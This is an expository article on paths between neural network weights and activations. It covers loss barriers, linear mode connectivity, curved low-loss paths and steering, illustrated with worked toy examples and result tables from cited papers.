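# Paths Between Behavioural Modes in Neural Networks: Barriers, Path Lengths and Detours

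## Behavioural modes, paths and the spaces they run through

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Two networks of the same design but with different weights may give the same answer to every question or to hardly any. A single network with fixed weights also behaves differently depending on the input, as when a chatbot complies with one request and refuses another. Researchers compare two networks, or two behaviours of one network, by drawing a path between them and checking what the network does at points along it. The path can run through the space of weights or the space of the network's internal activity, so a point halfway along is either a new set of weights or a new pattern of activity in a network whose weights stay the same.

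### Weights, layers and loss

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of weights (the bias), and passes every entry of the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice of function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining trained networks, uses a formula that in simplified notation reads

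z′ = φ(Wz + b)

where z is the incoming vector, W the matrix, b the bias, φ the non-linear function and z′ the vector that goes on to the next layer. The entries of z′ are the layer's activations, and each entry belongs to one unit of the layer, or neuron. Weights and activations are easy to confuse, since both are lists of numbers. Once training has ended, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, whereas the network computes its activations afresh every time.

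Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers on a set of examples get worse. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that came next. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes a slight change to the weights that would lower the loss on that batch, and makes the change. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, two training runs on the same data end with different weights, often at nearly the same loss.

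### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers, which move information between token positions, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If someone changes the stream halfway through the network, the change is therefore available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

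The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 entries. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores. This gives the output distribution, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's prediction comes from the last token position, the only one from which attention can reach the whole prompt.

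### Three spaces

A list of numbers can also be the coordinates of a point, so researchers can draw a path in any of three spaces.

Parameter space has one axis for every weight, including biases. A model with eight billion weights is one point in a space of eight billion dimensions, and every other point is another network with the same architecture, trained or untrained. Different points can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, moves the network to a new point without changing its outputs. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state a general test for measurements of a network's internal representations: if changing the weights without changing the function changes the measurement, then the measurement describes those particular weights, not the function.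 The distance between two networks' weights fails the same test, because two points that are far apart may compute the same function with the neurons in a different order.

Activation space is the space of vectors a network computes at a chosen layer and token position. A stream with 4,096 entries gives a space with 4,096 dimensions. Each point in the space is an internal state of one network with fixed weights, and each prompt puts the network at one such point. Activation spaces at two layers may have the same number of dimensions, but Yao and colleagues point out that carrying a direction from one to the other requires an explicit translation rule.

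The third space holds output distributions. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) call it behaviour space in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They keep it small by tracking only the tokens that matter to a task. For questions about weekdays, they record the probability of each of the seven days and group everything else into an eighth class, "other". The eight probabilities are positive and add up to one. If there were only three options, the possible distributions would form a flat triangle, and the distribution of a model nearly certain of one option would lie close to a corner.

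For a given prompt, the weights determine the activations, and the layers above the chosen one turn those activations into an output distribution. A path through parameter space or activation space therefore produces a second path through output distributions, which is the one observed as behaviour.

### Two meanings of "mode"

In work on parameter space, a mode is a low-loss solution that training reaches. Crisostomi uses the word this way for networks that share an architecture and a task but start from different random weights. Two image classifiers trained this way are separate modes, even if they label almost every photograph the same.

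A behavioural mode is a region of parameter space or activation space in which the network behaves in one recognisable way. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes activation space as a cluster of closely packed basins, regions toward which a language model's layers pull nearby activations. In this picture, refusal and compliance have separate basins, and so do English, Chinese and Greek. A model can have many modes of this kind and move between them without any change to its weights.

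The two meanings of "mode" do not correspond one to one. Two training runs may end at different modes in the first sense but the same behavioural mode, because both networks do the same thing. A single trained network, which is one mode in the first sense, may also have dozens of behavioural modes in its activation space.

### What a point on a straight line is

The simplest path from a point a to a point b is the straight line

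(1 − t)a + tb

with t running from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the formula gives a, at t = 1 it gives b, and at t = 0.5 it gives the average of the two, entry by entry. Researchers call this linear interpolation.

In parameter space, a and b are two complete settings of the weights, and the two networks must have the same design so that their weights pair up. Every value of t between the ends gives a new network, which nobody has trained but which can be run on any input to measure its loss. Its outputs are not the average of the two original networks' outputs, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. For example, a toy network with two weights and no non-linear function takes a number x and returns w₂ × w₁ × x. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both return x unchanged, but the midpoint between them, (1¼, 1¼), returns about 1.56 times x. If x is the right answer, the loss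 is zero at both ends and positive in the middle. Researchers call the height of such a rise the loss barrier. The loss stays at zero along a curved path between the same two settings, where w₁ shrinks gradually from 2 to ½ and w₂ always equals 1/w₁.

In activation space, the weights stay fixed and each point on the line is an internal state. To find out what a point does, a researcher runs the network on a prompt up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation there with the point, and runs the remaining layers. Any vector of the right length will produce some output, but there may be no text that would put the network in that state. The ends of the path are sometimes artificial too. Wurgaft and colleagues average the activations from many prompts that share an answer, and the network may never reach that average by itself. The choice of layer and position also limits what a swap can reveal,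 because the output stays the same all along the path if the answer does not depend on the activation there.

The formula gives a mixture of two output distributions, which is always a valid distribution. If one model puts nearly all its probability on Monday and another puts nearly all of it on Thursday, the halfway mixture gives each of those days a probability of about half. Tuesday and Wednesday each get only the average of their probabilities under the two models.

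A straight line in one space usually becomes a curve in the next. This happens even at the top of a transformer, where only the final matrix and the softmax remain (leaving aside a rescaling step that most transformers apply first). In an invented example, one activation gives Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday probabilities of 80, 12, 6 and 2 per cent, and another gives the same figures in reverse order. Averaging the two distributions gives 41, 9, 9 and 41 per cent. Averaging the two activations averages the scores instead. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the resulting probabilities are proportional to the geometric means of the original ones, which gives about 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent after normalisation. Lower in the network, many non-linear layers still have to act on the swapped vector, so there is no such simple formula.

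### From Monday to Thursday

Suppose a language model answers "Monday" when asked which day comes two days after Saturday, and "Thursday" when asked which day comes three days after Monday. A researcher who compares only the two internal states learns that the answers differ and how far apart the vectors lie. To study the states in between, she can replace the model's internal state with successive points along a path from one to the other and record the most likely answer at each point. The answers might run Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. They might also jump from Monday to Thursday at a single point, or pass through words that are not days. All of these outcomes are consistent with the same two endpoints, but they suggest different accounts of how the network arranges the days.

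The route matters as well as the ends. Weekdays form a cycle, so an orderly path from Monday to Friday could also run backwards through Sunday and Saturday. If the path is curved, its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends gives the detour ratio, which measures how far the path departs from a straight line. The route also matters in parameter space, because a researcher can't tell from equal loss values whether two networks lie in one broad low-loss region or have a stretch of useless networks between them.

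The researcher chooses the path, and the network does not follow it in ordinary use; t is neither training time nor depth in the network. An orderly sequence of answers along the path is evidence about how the upper layers respond to those particular states, but weaker evidence that the network relies on such states when it answers a question by itself. The researcher can also test only a limited number of points, so she may miss a narrow rise in loss or a brief change of answer between two of them.

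### Steering and the linear representation hypothesis

Steering means changing a model's activations during a run to change its output. In the most common form, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a fixed steering vector and α sets the strength. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives the example of a vector for truthfulness, which one could make by averaging the activations on several true statements and subtracting the activations on similar false ones. When h is a and v is b − a, steering moves the model along the straight line from a to b, with α in place of t.

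Researchers who steer in straight lines usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses has such a direction, from a weak version, in which some features do. They argue that either version is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of test data. If a concept lies along a direction, a straight path along it changes how strongly the concept is present. But if the natural activations for a concept such as the weekdays lie along a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve, and the upper layers receive activations unlike those that ordinary text produces.

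## The loss barrier on a straight line between two trained networks

Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. Papers measure the height of a loss barrier from different baselines, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a given pair of networks has a barrier.

### Two definitions

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, take the highest value on the line and subtract the average of the values at its two ends. They worked with the error rate, the share of images that a network labels wrongly, but the same formula serves for the loss:

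mean-based barrier = max L((1 − t)a + tb) − ½(L(a) + L(b))

Here a and b are the two settings of the weights, L is the loss, and the maximum is over all t from 0 to 1. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, instead compare the loss at each point with a level that slides from one end loss to the other:

line-based barrier = max [L((1 − t)a + tb) − ((1 − t)L(a) + tL(b))]

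If the loss is the same at both ends of the line, the two formulas give the same barrier. In the earlier toy network with two weights, for example, both give about 0.32 if x = 1 and the loss is the squared error.

The two formulas can give different barriers when one network is better than the other. Suppose the end losses are 0.1 and 0.5 and the loss rises linearly between them. The highest loss on the path is 0.5 and the average of the end losses is 0.3, so the mean-based barrier is 0.2. The line-based barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds the linear interpolation between the end losses. Entezari and colleagues prefer their line-based version for this reason. The mean-based barrier is always at least half the difference between the end losses, even if no mixture is worse than the worse network.

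The line-based barrier can also be the larger of the two. If the loss in the same example jumps to 0.5 a quarter of the way along and stays there, the mean-based barrier is still 0.2, but the sliding level at that point is 0.2, so the line-based barrier is 0.3. A line-based barrier of zero does not guarantee a good mixture. In the example with the even rise, the midpoint has a loss of 0.3, three times that of the better network.

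Both definitions of the barrier remain in use. *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for combining networks, measures the barrier from the average of the two end losses. *BUMP* (2026) does the same but restricts the definition to networks with roughly equal losses, for which both definitions give nearly the same barrier. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) measures from the linear interpolation between the end losses and also requires those losses to be comparable.

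### How to measure it

The researcher picks some values of t, runs the mixture for each on a dataset and records its average loss. Each value requires a full pass over the data, so the number of values varies. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses steps of 0.1 when measuring the accuracy of image models. Entezari and colleagues evaluated only the midpoint, after checking that the value there differed from the maximum by less than 0.0001 for their networks.

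The highest loss measured at sampled points on the line can be lower than the true maximum, but not higher. Measuring only the midpoint also hides the difference between the two definitions of the barrier, because the baseline that moves linearly from one network's loss to the other's equals their average there. The barrier varies between pairs of networks, so Entezari and colleagues measured five pairs for each setting, and Frankle and colleagues averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and training runs.

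Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the barrier on training data or on test data, which shows how the mixtures handle new examples. Entezari and colleagues report training loss by default. Frankle and colleagues measured error on both training and test data and found nearly identical barriers for their smaller networks. For their two largest networks, the barrier was slightly higher on the training data. One of these two, Inception-v3, met their criterion for connectivity on test data but never on training data.

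Loss and accuracy can also give different barriers. *BUMP* defines an accuracy barrier by comparing the lowest accuracy on the line with the average accuracy of the two ends. This barrier is limited in practice because a bad network on the line does about as well as random guessing. With ten classes, guessing is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so two networks that each mislabel 8 per cent of images cannot have an accuracy barrier much above 82 percentage points. The loss has no such limit, and it can rise while accuracy stays the same.

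Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found a systematic case of this in very wide networks, which have many neurons per layer. They attribute it to the midpoint network producing roughly the sum of the two original networks' outputs, halved once for every layer. With four layers, its final scores are an eighth of the average of the original scores. Suppose each original network scores the right one of two answers 4 points above the wrong one, which the softmax turns into a probability of 98 per cent. At the midpoint, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points and the probability to 62 per cent. The midpoint network still answers correctly, but its loss is 0.47 instead of 0.02.

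Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores by a constant before computing the loss, a correction called temperature calibration. They estimated the constant on 20 per cent of the test data and measured the loss on the rest. The correction does not change any predicted label, so it removes only the part of the barrier caused by misplaced confidence.

For language models, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* reports perplexity as well as loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a barrier of 0.1 in the loss raises perplexity by about 11 per cent, whatever its starting level.

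### Stale statistics

Many image networks need one more step because they contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's activations to a standard mean and spread. During training, these layers compute the mean and spread from the current batch of examples. Afterwards, they use stored averages. A mixture of two networks has a mixture of their stored averages, which may not match the activations the mixture produces.

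The misfit can be severe. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) calculated its size at the midpoint in *REPAIR*. In the first layer, before the non-linear function, each neuron of the midpoint network computes the average of the two corresponding neurons in the original networks. If those two neurons have equal variance and correlation c across the data, the variance of their average is (1 + c)/2 times the original. They found a typical correlation of about 0.4, even after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, which means a loss of about 30 per cent of the variance. The calculation is not exact for deeper layers, but the shrinkage seems to compound. In a midpoint network with 35 layers, the variance had fallen almost to zero by the last layer, so the network could barely distinguish one input from another.

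The remedy is to run some training examples through the mixture and compute new averages. Jordan and colleagues found that about 5,000 examples were enough. In their test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the midpoint of two neuron-matched networks got less than 1 per cent of images right. A correction equivalent to recomputing the stored averages raised this to 53.2 per cent. The barrier between the same two networks can therefore be almost total or much lower, depending on whether the averages are recomputed, a step that a paper may mention only in passing. Jordan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had recomputed the averages when mixing independently trained networks, so older barrier figures for such networks are probably somewhat too high.

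One argument for leaving out the correction step is that it rescales the network, which then no longer lies exactly on the straight line, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. The question does not arise for most language models, because transformers' normalisation layers compute new statistics for every input.

### Splitting a training run

Frankle and colleagues introduced their barrier to find out when the random order of the training examples stops determining where a network ends up. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random order of examples and random alterations to the images. They then measured the error along the line between the two trained networks. With k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. The researchers called a network stable from step k if the barrier was below 2 percentage points of error,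 a margin that allows for noise and matches the small rises others had seen on curved low-loss paths.

When the split came at the start of training, only LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, was stable. For the larger networks, the error in the middle of the line rose to that of random guessing, even though the networks at both ends were accurate. The barrier shrank as the split moved later, and every network became stable well before the end of training. The table shows when each network became stable, measured on test data, and how well it performed by then. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

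| Network | Images | Share of training before a stable split | Test error at the split | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |

A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the trend. To check, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two CIFAR-10 networks and trained the copies for a full-length run after the split, no matter how late it came. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

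Two copies of ResNet-20 split 3 per cent of the way through training ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travels over the whole of training, yet the networks on the line between them reached full test accuracy. As the split moved later, the distance between the finished copies shrank gradually, with no visible change at the point where the barrier disappeared. The distance between two networks therefore could not have shown whether there was a barrier between them.

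Frankle and colleagues also found no relationship, in their full-size networks, between the barrier and the number of images that the two trained copies labelled differently. Copies separated by a high barrier disagreed on about as many images as copies with no barrier. Linear mode connectivity therefore describes the networks on the line between the two copies, and it is weak evidence that the copies themselves behave alike.

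Frankle and colleagues also used the experiment to study the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could have reached full accuracy if trained alone. They looked for such subnetworks by removing most of a trained network's weights and resetting the rest to their values at an earlier step. At the most extreme levels of removal they studied, the subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. For the larger networks, this meant resetting the weights to their values from early in training instead of from the start.

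### Connection without a shared start

The 2019 experiment covered image classifiers that began from the same random weights. Entezari and colleagues measured how the barrier between networks with different starting weights varied with width and depth. In networks with a single hidden layer, the barrier first grew as the layer became wider, peaked at about the width needed to fit the training data, and then shrank until it was small. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly. In deep VGG and ResNet image networks, it was high at every width they tested.

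Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of much wider, independently trained networks without matching their neurons. With ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the midpoint lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and with VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width it lost 1.3. The loss barriers were below 0.1, but only after temperature calibration; without it, the test loss at the midpoint stayed above that of the original networks. The result did not hold when they weakened weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. Their main tests used simple image datasets because the effect requires networks that are very wide for their task.

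At ordinary widths, it still matters whether two networks share their early training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that researchers commonly find linear mode connectivity when networks share an early stretch of training or when their neurons have first been aligned. Transformers with separate starting weights belong to the aligned case, and Theus and colleagues obtained low barriers between such language models only after an alignment more general than reordering neurons.

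### Fine-tuned copies of one base model

Most language models in use start from a shared base model. A developer pretrains this model on a large body of text, and then the developer or others fine-tune copies of it, which means training them further on smaller, more specific data. In the terms of the splitting experiment, the base model is the network at step k and each fine-tuned copy continues from there. Since image networks became stable after a fifth of their training or less, one would expect copies that share the whole of pretraining to have little or no barrier between them. This is an extrapolation, because the copies in the 2019 experiment continued on the same task and images in a different order, whereas fine-tuned copies usually see different data.

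A second reason to expect low barriers is that fine-tuning is usually short and moves the weights only a little, which keeps the copies close together. Suppose that the loss is smooth and that its slope along the line between two copies never falls faster than some rate κ per unit of distance. The worst case is a parabola that bends downward at rate κ. If the copies are a distance d apart, the top of that parabola is κd²/8 above the straight line joining its ends, so the line-based barrier cannot exceed κd²/8. Halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter. When d is large, the barrier can be far below the limit. The ResNet-20 copies show that two networks can be far apart without a barrier if the loss bends little along the line between them.

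*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) tested the expectation on language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. It measured next-token prediction loss while mixing the weights of related models, both one block of layers at a time and all blocks together. Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B passed both versions of the test. In each case the fine-tuning was post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Developers who average an assistant with a related reasoning model depend on results of this kind. For example, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) cites linear mode connectivity to justify such mixtures.

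Two other descendants of the smaller Qwen2.5 model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, failed both versions by a wide margin. Both come from continued pretraining, in which the developer resumes large-scale next-token training on new text, here code and mathematics. Another model from the same base passed, so a common origin does not guarantee a low barrier. Continued pretraining is typically longer than post-training, and it also changes the kind of text the model trains on. Either difference could have produced the barrier, and two models from one base are too few to separate their effects.

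The choice of barrier definition and test data also matters more for such specialised models than for two copies trained on the same images. A model trained further on mathematics may have a higher loss than its base on ordinary text and a lower loss on proofs. Because the two ends of the line then differ in loss, the mean-based barrier is positive on both datasets even if the loss changes evenly along the line. To show that mixing the weights itself raises the loss, a researcher would need to measure the line-based barrier, ideally on both kinds of text.

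## Curved paths of low loss between trained networks

Even when the straight line between two networks crosses a high barrier, a curved path between them may have lower loss. In 2018, two research groups independently found such paths between image classifiers trained from different random weights. Both groups used optimisation to find the paths, which limits what one can conclude from their success.

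### A worked example with two weights

The earlier toy network, which returns w₂ × w₁ × x, has a loss landscape small enough to draw. If the input and the right answer are both 1, its squared-error loss is

(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever the two weights, w₁ and w₂, multiply to 1. These points form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

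The points (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) lie on the positive branch. On the straight line between them, the product of the weights is 1 + 14.06t(1 − t), which rises to about 4.5 at the midpoint (2.125, 2.125). The loss there is about 12.4, whereas a network that always returns zero has a loss of 1. The hyperbola joins the same two points at zero loss, and every network on it returns its input unchanged. The curve is about 6.30 units long and the straight line about 5.30, so the detour ratio is 1.19.

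The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also compute this function, but no low-loss path joins them. On any continuous path between them, w₁ goes from 1 to −1, so it must pass through zero. At that point the network returns zero whatever the value of w₂, and the loss is exactly 1. The loss on the straight line between them peaks at 1, at the midpoint, so no curve can have a lower peak.

### Training a curve with one adjustable point

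For a network with millions of weights, nobody can read the low-loss curve off a formula. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, turned the search into a form of training. They trained two networks, a and b, from different random weights and held both fixed. They then chose a family of curves from a to b with one adjustable point θ, which is a full setting of the weights. One family consists of chains of two straight segments, from a to θ and from θ to b. The other consists of quadratic Bezier curves, smooth arcs that bend towards θ without usually passing through it:

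(1 − t)²a + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²b

Each training step picks a random t between 0 and 1, builds the network at that point of the curve, measures its loss on a batch of training examples, and shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss over all values of t. The average can be low even if the loss has a narrow peak, so Garipov and colleagues evaluated each finished curve at 121 evenly spaced values of t and reported the maximum. For networks with batch normalisation, they recomputed the stored averages at every point.

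In the two-weight example, a Bezier curve with θ at (−⅛, −⅛) passes through (1, 1), and the loss along it never exceeds about 0.10. The loss at θ is 0.97, but the curve does not pass through θ.

The table gives test error for some of the image networks in the study. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

| Network | Images | Worse end | Peak on straight line | Peak on Bezier curve | Peak on chain | Detour ratio, Bezier | Detour ratio, chain |
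|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 1.55 | 1.83 |
| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 2.13 | 3.48 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% | 10.4% | 1.83 | 1.95 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% | 30.9% | 1.52 | 1.64 |

On most of these curves, the test error stays within two percentage points of the error at the worse end. The exception is the chain between the two Wide ResNets, where the test error more than doubles at its worst point, even though the networks on the chain make no errors on the training images. Garipov and colleagues also joined two recurrent networks that predict the next word of a text. The test perplexity was about 79 at the ends and rose to 616 on the straight line between them, but only to 84 on a Bezier curve.

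Linear mode connectivity is not transitive. In a chain, the loss is low on the straight line from an intermediate network θ to each end, but the straight line between the two ends has a high barrier.

Across all the networks in the study, the detour ratios range from 1.30 to 3.48. Training lowers only the loss and does nothing to keep the curve short, so these ratios describe the curves that the procedure happened to find. The curves are also not unique. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, starting both bends at the midpoint of the straight line. The bends ended up 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart. In a smaller network, the detour ratio fell as layer width increased. *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) found ratios close to 1 in two-layer networks without a non-linear function, and these also fell with width.

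### Stretching an elastic band

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for the path between two trained networks whose highest loss is as low as possible. They used the nudged elastic band, a method from molecular physics. It starts with a few settings of the weights, called pivots, spaced evenly along the straight line between the networks. Each step moves every pivot except the two ends downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the path. Without this restriction, pivots would slide away from the highest stretch of the path, where measurement matters most. After each step, the algorithm spaces the pivots evenly again.

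After every one or two thousand steps, the algorithm measures the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbouring pivots and inserts another pivot where the loss rises well above a straight-line estimate. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 such cycles for each pair of networks, which took about as much computation as training one network.

The band can get stuck on a path with a higher peak than necessary. Draxler and colleagues therefore used ten trained networks of each design. If the search has found low paths between networks A and B and between B and C, joining them gives a path from A to C whose peak is the higher of the two. The researchers kept trying to replace the worst paths and reported averages over the lowest set of paths that connected all ten networks. These averages somewhat understate the peak for a typical pair, because a pair without a direct path in this set is connected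 through other networks, and its peak is the highest one along that route.

| Network | Images | Training loss at ends | Peak training loss on path | Test error at ends | Peak test error on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
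| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

Draxler and colleagues call the paths between their deep networks essentially flat, but whether they are depends on what the loss is compared with. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the training loss peaks at 0.298, seven times its value at the ends of the path. That peak is still small compared with the loss of an untrained network (4.6) and the trained networks' own test loss (1.64). In an ordinary training run, this network's loss drops below 0.298 about halfway through, so the worst network on the path fits the training images about as well as a half-trained one. Its test error is only two percentage points higher than at the ends.

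The paths were "between 50% to 2.5 times longer" than the straight line. The detour ratio therefore ranged from 1.5 to either 2.5 or 3.5, depending on whether "2.5 times longer" means 2.5 times as long or 2.5 times the straight-line length added to it. Both ranges are close to the one Garipov and colleagues found with a different method.

### Different networks along the way

All the networks on the hyperbola compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues tested whether this was also true of their trained curves by averaging the predictions of two networks, which reduces errors only if the two make different mistakes. They paired the ResNet-164 at one end of a CIFAR-100 curve with networks farther and farther along it. The pair's test error began to fall at t ≈ 0.1, and from t = 0.4 onwards it was as low as that of a pair made from the two ends. The networks on the curve therefore do not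 all compute the same function, and one less than halfway along already differs usefully from the one at the start. This test does not show whether the networks also rely on different mechanisms.

Keeping accuracy constant along a path is much easier than keeping loss constant. In a network without batch normalisation whose non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero, one can shrink the first network's weights to zero, adjusting the biases to match, and then grow the second network from zero. This scaling doesn't change the predicted labels except at zero itself, but it shrinks the final scores, as happened at the midpoints that Ito and colleagues studied, and the training loss rises substantially. Garipov and colleagues describe this path to distinguish it from their own, since accuracy alone would not separate the two.

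### Curves from symmetry

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, construct curves without any search. They start from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss as it was. In the two-weight network, multiplying w₁ by a number g and dividing w₂ by g is a symmetry. With g = 1/16, it takes (4, 0.25) to (0.25, 4). Applying the change gradually, by raising g to the power t, gives the curve

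(4 × 16⁻ᵗ, 0.25 × 16ᵗ)

which passes through (1, 1) at t = ½ and follows the hyperbola exactly. In wider layers, g is an invertible matrix, and the matrix exponential and logarithm take the place of the power. The loss stays constant by construction, so there is no need to sample points.

The construction fails between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) because g is −1, whose fractional powers are not real numbers. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for networks with l layers of square weight matrices, no non-linear function, and full-rank data. The zero-loss settings of such a network form 2ˡ⁻¹ separate pieces. With one weight per layer, two layers give the two branches of the hyperbola, and three layers give four pieces. Adding a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, reduces the four pieces to three. In layers with at least two neurons, reordering the neurons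 can move a network from one piece to another.

Symmetry can also create very high barriers on straight lines. The points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on the same branch of the hyperbola, but the loss halfway between them is about 600, and it grows without limit as the pair becomes more lopsided. Zhao and colleagues prove that barriers can also be arbitrarily high in any network where the function between the last two layers scales in proportion to its input. Under a mild further condition, reordering the neurons between those two layers does not remove the barrier. Limiting the size of the weights also limits the barrier between networks related by this rescaling. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers still find low barriers in practice because gradient descent reaches only a small part of the zero-loss set.

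They also give a condition under which the straight line is nearly as good as the curve. Suppose that two networks a distance d apart are joined by a curve of constant loss that never bends more sharply than a circle of radius 1/k. Then every point on the straight line lies within

(1/k) × [1 − √(1 − (kd/2)²)]

of a setting with that same loss. This is the height of a circular arc above a chord of length d. Multiplying it by the steepest slope of the loss gives a limit on the barrier. When kd is small, the height is about kd²/8. The limit for fine-tuned copies had the same form, but κ there described how the loss bends, whereas k describes how the path bends.

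The hyperbola bends most sharply at (1, 1), where k is about 0.71. For the neighbouring points (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25), the formula gives a limit of 0.036, and their midpoint is 0.035 from the curve. For (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4), kd/2 is about 1.9, so the formula contains the square root of a negative number and gives no limit. The more sharply the curve bends, the closer together the ends must be for the formula to be useful. The formula also cannot hold for a curve that goes most of the way round a circle, because such a curve bends no more sharply than the short arc between the same ends but lies much farther from the chord.

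Exact symmetries cannot account for the low-loss paths found in 2018, because such symmetries join only networks that compute the same function. Any two of the ResNets or DenseNets that Draxler and colleagues trained shared at most 70 per cent of their misclassified test images, so they computed different functions. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to approximate symmetries of non-linear networks, but their guarantee in this case is weak. It allows the output to change by as much as its own size, so even a network that always returned zero would satisfy it.

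### Spare neurons

Draxler and colleagues explain the low paths by spare capacity, and the two-weight network can illustrate the idea. Suppose it has a second hidden neuron with weights v₁ and v₂, so that it returns (w₂w₁ + v₂v₁)x, and suppose that v₁ and v₂ are zero at both ends. A zero-loss path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) now exists:

1. Raise v₁ to 1 while v₂ is still zero, which has no effect on the output.
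2. Lower w₂ from 1 to 0 and raise v₂ from 0 to 1 at the same rate, so that the second neuron takes over.
3. Move w₁ from 1 to −1, which again has no effect because w₂ is zero.
4. Lower w₂ to −1 and v₂ to 0 at the same rate, so that the first neuron takes over again.
5. Return v₁ to zero.

Draxler and colleagues describe a similar manoeuvre in a small network that computes "exclusive or" with two hidden neurons. The two neurons cannot gradually swap roles without the network giving some wrong answers on the way, but they can if a third neuron temporarily takes over from one of them.

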